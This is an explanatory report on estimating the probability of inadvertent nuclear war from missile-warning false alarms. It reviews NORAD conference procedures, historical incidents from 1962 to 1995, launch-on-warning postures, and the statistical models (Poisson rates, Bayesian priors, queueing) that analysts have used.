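# Estimating the Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War When Warning and Launch Are Automated

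## How a false alarm could lead to nuclear war

An inadvertent nuclear war begins when a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and launches what its leaders think is a counterattack but is actually a first strike. No such war has happened. It is possible because the United States and Russia both built systems to detect incoming missiles, and both kept forces that could launch before those missiles landed. Satellites and radars sometimes produce false alarms, so a state that is ready to launch on warning risks launching by mistake. Weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time have all caused false alarms, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

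Since the 1980s, analysts have tried to estimate the probability of an inadvertent nuclear war. Most start from the American warning system because the United States once published figures on its false alarms and the Soviet Union did not.

### Inadvertent, accidental and deliberate war

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three routes to nuclear war. In a deliberate first attack, leaders choose to attack with a correct understanding of the situation. In an accidental or unauthorized launch, safeguards or control procedures fail, and a weapon is launched or explodes without an order from the leadership. In inadvertent war, the weapons work as designed, but leaders order an attack because of a false belief. Locks and launch codes do little to prevent this, because the person authorized to use them is the one who is mistaken. Brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately raises the danger of war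 to pressure an opponent, combines all three routes.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, calls "accidental" what Barrett and colleagues call inadvertent. The words also have different meanings in the study of escalation. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, uses "inadvertent escalation" to mean that one side in a conventional war crosses the other's nuclear threshold without realizing it. In accidental escalation, the leaders know where the threshold is, but their forces cross it by mistake, perhaps by bombing the wrong target. Neither kind of escalation requires a false alarm, and the calculations that follow leave both out.

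### From a sensor to the president

Much of what the public knows about the American chain comes from a Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Some of the conference names have changed since then. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US military instruction that refers to National Event and National Threat conferences, though newer rules may have replaced that instruction. The older names remain in the probability models.

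Suppose a satellite detects a hot infrared flash over a Soviet missile field. A computer at a ground station compares the signal with the signatures of earlier launches. An operator sees the result, and the computer sends a message to the command posts. In 1980 these were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center in Maryland. Many harmless sources give off a similar infrared signal. Engineers could make the system less sensitive, but that would raise the chance of a missed attack, a real one that the system or its operators do not recognize in time. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzes, this balance can be adjusted, but no setting eliminates false reports.

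The flash leads to a Missile Display Conference, the first of three conference levels. The duty officer at any of the four posts can call one. NORAD staff telephone the sensor site to ask whether its screens show a launch. According to Marsh, other teams check whether the object is one of the more than 4,000 already in space, whether the sun has been active, and whether there is any relevant intelligence. NORAD's commander then judges whether there is a threat to North America. Nearly all alarms end at this point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, from February 1985, describes the procedure as a routine response to foreign missile launches.

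If the commander thinks there may be a threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brings in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They try to establish what kind of threat it is and take first steps to protect the forces. One such conference was held in March 1980, after the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kurile Islands and the projected danger area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the conference began at 21:32 and ended five minutes later, once trackers had placed the impacts in Kamchatka. By then Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness and the airborne command post had started moving.

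Ground radar is an important check on the satellite warning at this stage. Radar tracks solid objects while the satellite detects heat, so a single natural phenomenon is unlikely to fool both. Engineers call this cross-check dual phenomenology. In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander reports high confidence if more than one type of sensor confirms the threat, and low confidence otherwise.

The third level, the Missile Attack Conference, brings in the president. Barrett and colleagues knew of no American case up to 2013. The nearest equivalent they found was in Russia in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. The warning reached the Russian leadership, which decided not to fire.

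The time left after this conferring is the decision time (w), the interval between a usable warning and the last moment when a launch order could still be carried out. Marsh allows three minutes to transmit and execute the order, which leaves the president at best about 20 minutes against a land-based missile and two and a half against one from a submarine. In her worst submarine case, the president has no time to decide.

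At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater traced these false displays to one faulty circuit in the equipment that passed NORAD's results to the other posts. To confirm that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit had been replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

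Having two sensor families doesn't protect against this kind of fault if everyone looks only at NORAD's processed message, because the error enters after the sensor stage. People found the error by comparing feeds. The sensors showed nothing, different posts saw different numbers, and the supposed attack followed no sensible pattern. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was none.

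Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since the machines had erred and the people had judged correctly. That reasoning seems fair for June 1980 but is weaker as a general rule, because people can also misjudge a warning. On 9 November 1979, simulated data got into NORAD's computers, and its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. Eight minutes later, according to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether controllers busy with stray data would have recognized a real attack if one had followed.

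### Launch on warning and launch under attack

A state that detects an attack can wait, absorb it, and answer with whatever survives. Alternatively, it can be ready to fire before impact, under a policy of either launch on warning or launch under attack. As the models mostly use the terms, launch on warning requires evidence from one family of sensors, while launch under attack requires two families to agree. The second confirmation screens out many false alarms, but it takes time. In Marsh's timings, it arrives between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after launch. A missile from a nearby submarine may need only nine to twelve minutes to arrive, so a state that requires two confirmations may be unable to launch before impact. That risk is the main argument for launch on warning, although the short time to decide is also the main argument against relying on it.

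The definitions in the literature vary more than this suggests. Marsh collected several:

- Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, who simulated the problem on a computer, take launch on warning to mean that a state launches if it cannot rule a threat out.
- John Steinbruner treats the two postures as one: launching on reliable evidence of an attack, before its effects are felt.
- Paul Bracken's version gives military commanders emergency authority in advance, with instructions to use it if signs of attack appear.
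- Marsh's own definitions turn on NORAD's assessment, with low confidence sufficient for launch on warning and high confidence necessary for launch under attack.

Two authors could agree on every fact about the sensors and still report very different risks because they define "launch on warning" differently. Under Sennott and Crissey's definition, every false alarm that outlasts the decision time leads to war. Barrett and colleagues allow for a leader who waits despite the warning, and they give the launch its own probability.

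It is also unclear which posture either country has held, and some of the vagueness may be intentional. Marsh wrote in 1985 that American policy was launch under attack. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use launch under attack in calm periods and launch on warning in a crisis. They draw partly on the command-and-control scholar Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a bad enough crisis, the intelligence would already count as one of the two, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough.

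In nearly all of these accounts, a person gives the launch order. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes that order as the end of a long process involving many systems, which launch on warning can compress into minutes. Automated launch of the kind that Barrett attributes to Russia's "Dead Hand" system needs a separate model.

### Four tools for the calculation

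The first tool turns a rate into a probability. Let λ (lambda) be the false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms of a given seriousness per year. If alarms arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the probability of at least one during a period t is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

where exp(−λt) is the chance of none. Marsh uses a rate of one per year for alarms that reached a Threat Assessment Conference. Over a full year that gives P = 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63. It falls short of certainty because some years would bring two or three such alarms and others none. Over 27 minutes, which is 27/525,600 of a year, P is about 0.000051. When λt is small, P and λt are almost equal, which is why authors often pass from rates to probabilities without comment.

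Treating false alarms as independent simplifies the estimate, but some are related. On 6 June 1980, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as during the false alarm three days earlier, hoping to find the fault, and the same circuit caused a second alarm. These two alarms should therefore not be counted as independent events occurring at a constant rate.

Conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. If 5 of every 100 serious alarms are still unresolved when decision time ends, the probability that a serious alarm stays unresolved, given that it occurs, is 0.05. The launch probability (q) is also conditional, because it is the chance of a launch given that a serious alarm is still unresolved when decision time ends. Decades without a launch provide limited evidence about q because serious alarms have so rarely stayed unresolved that long.

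A fault tree works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that would cause it. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the event, so the failure rates are added. If sensors produce 0.6 serious false alarms a year and communications equipment produces 0.4, the total is 1 a year. At an AND gate, all the failures must occur together, so the rate of one is multiplied by the probability of the others. If there is one serious false alarm a year, with a 0.05 chance of staying unresolved, there are on average 0.05 unresolved alarms a year.

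Estimates can go badly wrong at AND gates. Marsh reasons that a mistaken launch under attack needs two false alarms, on different families of sensors, that overlap for long enough to act. With one alarm a year, and a 0.000051 chance that another follows within 27 minutes, she calculates an expected wait of at least 19,467 years. Under launch on warning, the expected wait is one year if the president acts on the first alarm. Nearly all of that difference depends on the two families failing independently. If one alarm in a hundred had a single cause that misled both families (a common-cause failure), the expected wait for a mistaken launch under attack would drop to about a century.

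The last tool is Bayes' rule. How far a signal should raise belief in an attack depends on how likely the attack was beforehand (the prior probability) and on how much more often the signal appears with an attack than without one. Suppose a sensor reports 99 percent of attacks and gives a false signal in one quiet hour out of 10,000. If an attack begins in one hour out of a million in calm times, then a million hours will produce about 100 false signals and one true one, so a signal means attack about 1 percent of the time. If the prior rises to one in a thousand in a severe crisis, the same sensor will produce 990 true signals and about 100 false ones over a million hours, so a signal means attack about 91 percent of the time. If officers assume the crisis prior when the danger is actually lower, they will still be 91 percent confident that a signal means attack, but they will be wrong much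 more often.

### The skeleton of an estimate

Put together, the tools give a short formula:

annual risk = rate of serious false alarms × chance that they stay unresolved × chance of launch

The yearly risk is the product of λ, the chance that a false alarm stays unresolved, and q. That chance depends on the decision time w and the resolution time y, which is the mean number of minutes needed to recognize a false alarm as false. With values invented for illustration, λ = 1, a 0.05 chance of staying unresolved and q = 0.02, the risk is 0.001 a year. Over fifty years, the risk is 1 − exp(−0.05), or a little under 5 percent. Each country has its own warning system, so a two-country estimate adds two such products.

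The formula should be applied to calm and crisis separately, as Barrett and colleagues do, because the factors tend to rise together. Suppose crises take up 1 percent of the time and alarms arrive at an average rate of one a year in both calm and crisis. In a crisis, 50 percent of alarms stay unresolved and 50 percent of those lead to launch, compared with 5 percent and 0.1 percent in calm. Adding the risks from the two periods gives an annual risk of about 0.0025. Averaging each factor over the whole year before multiplying would give about 0.0003, roughly eight times too low.

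## Counting false alarms and turning them into rates

An estimate of inadvertent nuclear war starts from a false-alarm rate, and only one long official series is public. It comes from a letter that the US Air Force's Space Command wrote in February 1984. Marsh printed the figures in her thesis:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
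|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Most routine conferences deal with operational matters. For example, NORAD holds one when it moves or adjusts a sensor, because the change may produce odd readings. Marsh and later modellers reserve the name Missile Display Conference for those that examined a possible threat, which numbered between 43 and 255 a year. Six alarms escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none led to a Missile Attack Conference.

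### What caused the serious alarms

Hart and Goldwater give a cause for each of the four Threat Assessment Conferences of 1979 and 1980. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. Simulated data caused the November 1979 conference. In March 1980, Soviet crews fired real missiles in training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that launches from that site were not unusual. A faulty circuit caused the June 1980 conference.

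William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, also explained one of the two conferences of 1978 in his memos. Odom (1978) reported in *Daily Report Item* that a computer mistake at the PARCS warning radar in North Dakota set off a seven-minute conference on 21 June. PARCS was one of the last sensors that would see an attack, so a warning that appeared there first was implausible.

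Marsh writes that in all these cases the sensor site's own display showed no sign of a launch. That is true of June 1980, but it can't be true of October 1979, when the error came from the radar itself, or of March 1980, when there really were missiles in the air. The difference matters for prevention because a telephone call to the site exposes a fault in NORAD's computers but not one in the site's own radar.

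The causes of some false alarms are also less certain than they sound. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software moved into the live warning display in November 1979 for reasons that nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The press reported that month that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After the alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

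Two alarms outside the United States appear in most of the models. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American land-based missiles in flight. The usual explanation is sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The second alarm was caused by a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Moscow's procedures and terms differed from the American ones, so modellers have to match each alarm to an American equivalent. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) treats the 1983 alarm as roughly a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further, and the 1995 alarm as roughly a Missile Attack Conference.

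Even within the American system, the level an alarm reached depended partly on how people handled it. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that in October 1979 one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He thought the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to call a more urgent conference, NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones. The staff considered it but held a Threat Assessment Conference instead. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

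The two alarms of June 1980 are a clearer example. They had the same cause and nearly the same display, and bomber crews started their engines on both 3 June and 6 June. But according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the staff did not raise the 6 June alarm to a Threat Assessment Conference. The official series therefore counts only the 3 June alarm. This may be why The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* lists five Threat Assessment Conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, while Hart and Goldwater list four.

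These borderline cases change the rate only modestly. An analyst who leaves out March 1980, because the sensors were right about the launch, counts five serious alarms in seven years, or 0.71 a year. One who keeps it and adds 6 June and a minor false alert on 28 May 1980, which became public only in 2012, counts eight, or 1.14 a year. The next disagreement changes the rate far more.

### Which alarms belong in the count

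In Sennott and Crissey's computer simulation, any false alarm that lasted longer than the decision time led to war. They counted the conferences on possible threats as false alarms. Those conferences were becoming more frequent, and the probability of war in their model rose with them. Marsh objected that NORAD does not regard these events as false alarms. Its staff resolve them through ordinary surveillance before anyone senior has a decision to make. Her definition requires a display that shows missiles heading for defended territory when there are none, and her calculations count only alarms that led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

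She also offered three explanations for the rising numbers. NORAD was bringing more sensitive sensors into service and had to test and calibrate them. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and NORAD recorded every launch it detected, even when intelligence had predicted the test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also changed the criteria for calling a conference. Because the command posts routinely conferred over foreign launches, a year of heavy Soviet testing would produce more conferences even if the warning system made no more mistakes.

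The choice of definition changes the rate enormously:

| What counts as a false alarm | Events per year |
|---|---|
| Every display conference, including routine ones | about 2,700 |
| Conferences on possible threats | about 143 |
| False data from computer or communications faults | 2 or 3 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | 0.86 |

The figure for computer faults is only an impression. NORAD's spokesmen gave it to Hart and Goldwater, and nobody had kept records of such faults before June 1980.

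Any of these rates can be the starting point for a sound estimate if the later factors apply to the same kind of alarm. Six of the 999 conferences on possible threats, or about 0.6 percent, led to a Threat Assessment Conference. Multiplying 143 a year by 0.6 percent gives 0.86 a year, the same rate as counting Threat Assessment Conferences directly. The estimate is wrong if it multiplies the rate for one kind of alarm by a probability for another. If 5 percent of Threat Assessment Conferences would stay unresolved when decision time ended, a rate of 0.86 a year would produce one unresolved alarm about every 23 years. Mistakenly applying that 5 percent to 143 a year would give about seven unresolved alarms every year.

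Marsh's objection holds in calm periods but is weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, who wrote that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated even an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. They therefore treat an unresolved Missile Display Conference during a crisis as equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference. If that assumption is correct, the events that Sennott and Crissey counted are dangerous, but only during the days or weeks of a crisis.

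### From six conferences to a yearly rate

Six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years give a rate of λ = 6/7, or 0.86 a year. Marsh wrote that there had been six in six years and used a rate of one a year, although her table covers seven years. This error raises the rate by a sixth.

A larger problem is that six is a small number. If alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate, the count in any period follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k alarms in t years is

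P(k) = exp(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

Six alarms in seven years are compatible with a range of rates. The lower limit of the 95 percent interval is the rate at which six or more alarms would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 2.2 expected alarms over seven years, or 0.31 a year. The upper limit is the rate at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 13.1 expected alarms over the same period, or 1.87 a year.

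The interval therefore runs from about 0.3 to 1.9, a sixfold range. Disagreements about individual cases only move the estimate between 0.71 and 1.14, so an analyst gains little by debating whether 6 June belongs in the list. The probability of at least one serious alarm in a given year is 1 − exp(−0.86), or 58 percent, with 27 percent and 85 percent at the two ends of the interval.

### Was the rate constant?

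The interval accounts only for random variation around a fixed rate. The yearly counts were 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, which doesn't look much like a fixed rate.

One standard check compares the variance of the counts with their mean, which are equal in a Poisson distribution. Here the variance is 1.14 and the mean is 0.86. If six alarms fell at random into seven years, the counts would be at least this uneven about 31 percent of the time, so by this check the counts are consistent with a Poisson distribution. But the check doesn't account for the order of the years. The probability that six random alarms would all fall within some run of three consecutive years is about 3 percent. This suggests that the alarms were clustered, although a test invented after seeing the pattern gives somewhat weaker evidence.

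The rate of conferences on possible threats clearly changed over the period. If it had been constant at 143 a year, most years would have fallen within about 12 of that average, but the first year was 100 below it and the last was 112 above.

From 1978 to 1980, six of 297 conferences on possible threats led to a Threat Assessment Conference. From 1981 to 1983, none of 659 did. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because if every conference over those six years had been equally likely to go further, the probability of all six cases falling in the first three years would be less than one in a thousand.

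The drop has two plausible explanations: repairs and a change of procedure. After the June alarms, NORAD changed the message it used to test its lines so that it no longer had the form of an attack report, and gave its own staff a display of what the other command posts were receiving. These repairs should have reduced the number of false alarms. Marsh also reports that, by the time she wrote, if the sensor site could not confirm a threat, NORAD's commander would probably stop and look for a fault in his own system without calling a Threat Assessment Conference. That would remove some alarms from the count without preventing them. We can't tell from the series how much of the drop each change explains.

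The three quiet years, 1981–1983, are weak evidence, because a system averaging one serious alarm a year would go three years without any about 5 percent of the time. An analyst who used only 1978–1980 would estimate two a year, and one who used only 1981–1983 could not rule out nearly one a year.

An older count suggests a lower rate. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that seven false alarms had occurred since the first missile-warning radars began operating in 1960, and that NORAD's commander had assessed "no" confidence in the threat each time. That is about 0.4 false alarms a year. It is unclear whether all seven would have led to Threat Assessment Conferences under the later system, so combining the two series would be a mistake.

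Crises are another reason to doubt that false alarms occur at a constant rate. A list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which draws on Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, includes two false missile warnings on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. That morning, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They became confused and told NORAD to expect an impact near Tampa at 9:02. That evening, operators at a new radar site at Laredo mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia.

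The crisis helped cause both false alarms. The military had rushed unfinished radars into service. Overlapping radars that might have contradicted Moorestown were not working, and the facility that normally warned the radar crews of passing satellites had been given other duties. At 0.86 alarms a year, a 30-day alert like that of 1962 would have only about a 1 in 420 chance of two or more alarms. The comparison is loose because the equipment of 1962 was much cruder than that of 1980, but it suggests that false alarms become more frequent during a crisis, when they are most dangerous.

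*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses baseball to explain the difference between a historical rate and a probability for a particular year. The Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 0.018 times a year, but bookmakers gave them a one-in-six chance for 2018 because they had a good team. Similarly, 0.86 is a yearly average for the American system of 1977–1983, so an estimate for a given month has to consider what is happening then.

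### Estimating a failure that has never happened

Six events are enough to estimate a rate, but other parts of the calculation concern events that have never occurred. No leader, for example, has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. Setting the probability of such a launch to zero would be a mistake, because even a moderately dangerous system would usually produce a short run of good outcomes.

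Barrett and colleagues handle this with Bayes' rule. Suppose there have been n occasions on which a failure could have happened, each with the same unknown probability p, and it never did. The probability of such a record is (1−p)^n. Next, the analyst must say how plausible each value of p was before the record existed. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then makes the plausibility of each p proportional to (1−p)^n. The area under that curve is 1/(n+1), so multiplying by n+1 turns it into a proper probability distribution:

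f(p) = (n+1)(1−p)^n

The average value of 1−p under this distribution is (n+1)/(n+2). Subtracting this from 1 gives the mean of p, 1/(n+2). The mean is 1/2 with no trials, 1/3 after one trial without failure, and 1/12 after ten.

Barrett and colleagues apply this method to the chance that leaders launch after a false alarm reaches the level of a Missile Attack Conference. For calm periods they count one trial, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so f(p) = 2(1−p) and the mean is one in three. For a crisis they count no trials, so the prior stays uniform and the mean is one in two.

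Those alarming numbers come mostly from the prior. A single peaceful outcome is weak evidence of what leaders would do next time, so after one trial 95 percent of the distribution's weight is still spread between 0 and 0.78. A different prior gives a very different mean. The table compares the uniform prior with two alternatives. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice in statistics, gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. The sceptical prior starts from an average launch probability of 1 percent.

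| Trials without failure | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.071 | 0.0094 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.0082 | 0.0063 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |

(All three priors are beta distributions, for which the mean after n trials without failure is a/(a+b+n). The uniform prior has a = b = 1, the Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2, and the sceptical prior has a = 1 and b = 99.)

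The three opinions agree to within a factor of two after 999 trials, but the step that matters most has had only one. After one trial, the opinions differ by a factor of 34, and the sceptic's has hardly changed.

Counting more trials does not get around this. All six Threat Assessment Conferences ended without a launch, so with n = 6 the estimator gives a mean launch probability of 1/8 per conference. At 0.86 conferences a year, that is one mistaken launch about every nine years. Using the 999 conferences on possible threats instead lowers the mean to 1/1,001, but at 143 conferences a year, that is still one launch every seven years.

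Both answers are close to the length of the record because of how the rate is calculated. If n alarms occur in T years without a launch, the estimated launch rate is n/T × 1/(n+2), which approaches 1/T as n grows. Seven years of records therefore give an estimate of roughly one launch in seven years, and 35 years of similar records would give roughly one in 35, however good or bad the warning system was. Counting more minor events adds trials but almost no information about the danger. To learn more, an analyst has to use what is known about how the system works and break the path to a launch into steps that have been observed more often.

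Using the estimator also means assuming that the trials are alike. In 1995 the Russian leadership faced a single rocket at a time of good relations with the West. Their decision not to launch is weak evidence of what a different leader would do if warned of many missiles, and even weaker evidence of what American leaders would do.

### Sixty incidents and fourteen scenarios

Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, which they thought was perhaps the largest such dataset available. They also sorted the ways a nuclear war could begin into 14 scenarios.

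The scenarios form two main branches. In the first, a state knowingly makes a first strike, usually after a crisis or a conventional war has escalated. In the second, inadvertent nuclear war, a state makes a first strike that its leaders believe is retaliation. That false belief can come from a technical glitch or human error in the monitoring system, or from a real event that resembles an attack, such as a military exercise or a scientific rocket. It can also come from a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as one set off by accident or by terrorists.

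Baum and colleagues describe each state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons and a threshold above which it would use them. Both change over time. Tension with another state raises the inclination, and a false alarm can raise it suddenly in only one state. Since nobody knows either level exactly, the probability of war at a given moment is the probability that the inclination is above the threshold.

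Many of the incidents did not involve missile warning. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and someone had to drive a car toward the runway to stop them. This incident belongs in a history of nuclear danger, but it should not be counted in λ, because no sensor reported an attack.

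Other incidents are hard to interpret even after decades of research. In October 1962 American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others Arkhipov only helped calm him, and the submarine was never close to firing.

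Baum and colleagues therefore do not estimate a probability of war from the dataset. They say that doing so would take considerable guesswork, partly because experts disagree about how close these incidents came to war. The dataset does not give a false-alarm rate either, because its contents depend on what became public and what the researchers judged worth including. Its sixty incidents between 1945 and 2018 average about 0.8 a year. That is very near the rate of Threat Assessment Conferences, but the similarity is a coincidence, since the conference rate is a count of a single type of event in an official log.

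### What remains secret

The United States has published no comparable yearly figures since the mid-1980s. When Barrett and colleagues modelled the risk in 2013, they still relied on the series that ended in 1983. False alarms continued after 1983. According to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. That description would fit both a low count of Threat Assessment Conferences and a steady rate of faults.

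New documents have appeared since, mainly from the Carter administration. The alert of 28 May 1980 became public in 2012 through a memo from Brown to Carter, though its details were still classified. In 2022 the National Security Archive published further records on the conferences of 1977–1980, including Odom's early-morning call. These releases give much more detail about alarms that the official series already covers and show how loosely its categories fitted events, but they add no years to it. The best-known American false alarm since the series ended, the missile warning sent to phones across Hawaii in January 2018, came from a state emergency agency, not the military warning system.

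Some events were kept secret, and others were never recorded. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, people have reasons to keep quiet about mishaps, including avoiding blame and protecting their unit's reputation. If the count missed half of all serious alarms, the true rate would be 1.7 a year, which is still within the statistical interval but at the top of it.

The public record for the Soviet Union and Russia consists of a few famous cases, with no yearly totals. The alarms of 1983 and 1995 aren't enough to estimate a rate, because outsiders don't know how many others there were or how the staff classified them. Even less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. Barrett and colleagues assume that a false indication of attack is equally likely in the United States and Russia, which in effect applies the American figures to Russia, which has never published its own.

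## Calculating whether an alarm is resolved in time

The outcome of a serious false alarm depends partly on timing. The duty staff need a few minutes to recognize that the alarm is false, and the leadership has limited time before a launch order would come too late. In the 1980s, several analysts estimated both periods and calculated how often an alarm would still be unresolved at the deadline.

### How many minutes the leadership has

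Marsh divided a missile's flight time into steps and gave each one a time. Suppose a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. A satellite flags a possible launch within 30 seconds, and by minute two it has reported the probable launch point and direction. The computers take another half-minute to label the event a threat. Radar confirms it three to seven minutes later, depending on the missile's path, and NORAD's commander takes half a minute to state his confidence. The president must decide by minute 27, because it takes three minutes to encode the order, check it and fire the missiles. That leaves the president 17 to 21 minutes to decide after the commander's statement.

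The three-minute figure came from training exercises. Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, since crews receiving a real launch order might be shocked or confused, or refuse to believe it. If the launch takes six minutes, the president has 14 to 18 minutes.

The same steps barely fit into the flight time of a submarine-launched missile. If the missile takes 12 minutes to arrive, the president must decide by minute nine, but radar confirmation comes between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after launch. At best he has three minutes, and at worst the deadline passes before the radar detects the missile. If launching the retaliation takes six minutes, he has no time even in the best case. He also has less time if the submarine is closer to the coast or the missile flies on a low trajectory, which the radar detects later.

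A president can gain time by not waiting for the radar. Against a land-based missile he would then have about 20 minutes even if the radar was slow, but he would be acting on a low-confidence assessment.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the same sequence and concluded that there would be almost no time to decide unless a state adopted launch on warning. Barrett and colleagues later took their decision times (w) from this work. The table gives the pessimistic, best-guess and optimistic values in minutes:

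| Country receiving the warning | Apparent attack | Launch under attack | Launch on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missiles | 8 / 15.25 / 22.5 | 15 / 20.25 / 25.5 |
| United States | Submarine missiles | 0 / 0 / 2.5 | 0 / 3.25 / 5.5 |
| Russia | Land-based missiles | 2 / 11 / 20 | 9 / 16 / 23 |
| Russia | Submarine missiles | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

Russia has less time than the United States in nearly every case. The submarine figures assume the submarines are close by, so they would change if both countries kept them farther away.

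### From minutes to a probability

In 1984, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey built a queueing model of false alarms alongside their computer simulation. Queueing theory was developed for problems such as customers who arrive at a counter at random and take different lengths of time to serve. In the model, the alarms are the customers, and serving an alarm means finding out what caused it. If that takes longer than the leadership can wait, the alarm leads to war.

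To turn this into a formula, an analyst needs to know how resolution times vary. The simplest assumption is that the staff are equally likely to resolve an open alarm in any given minute, however long they have already been working on it. If the mean resolution time is y, the chance of resolving the alarm in a very short interval dt is dt/y. Let S(t) be the probability that the alarm is still unresolved after t minutes. Then

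S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − dt/y)

so S falls at a rate of S/y. Every alarm is unresolved at the start, so S(0) = 1, and the solution is S(t) = exp(−t/y). This is the exponential distribution. Setting t equal to the decision time gives

P(unresolved) = exp(−w/y)

If the decision time equals the mean resolution time, y, 37 percent of alarms remain unresolved when the decision time ends. Drawing on Wallace and colleagues and on Sennott, Barrett and colleagues put y between 1 and 6 minutes, with 3.5 as the most likely value. If y is 3.5 minutes, every additional 2.4 minutes of decision time halves the share of alarms left unresolved.

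The next step is to apply that share to the number of alarms. If λ is the alarm rate and T is the length of the crisis, the expected number of unresolved alarms is λT × exp(−w/y), and the probability of at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−λT × exp(−w/y))

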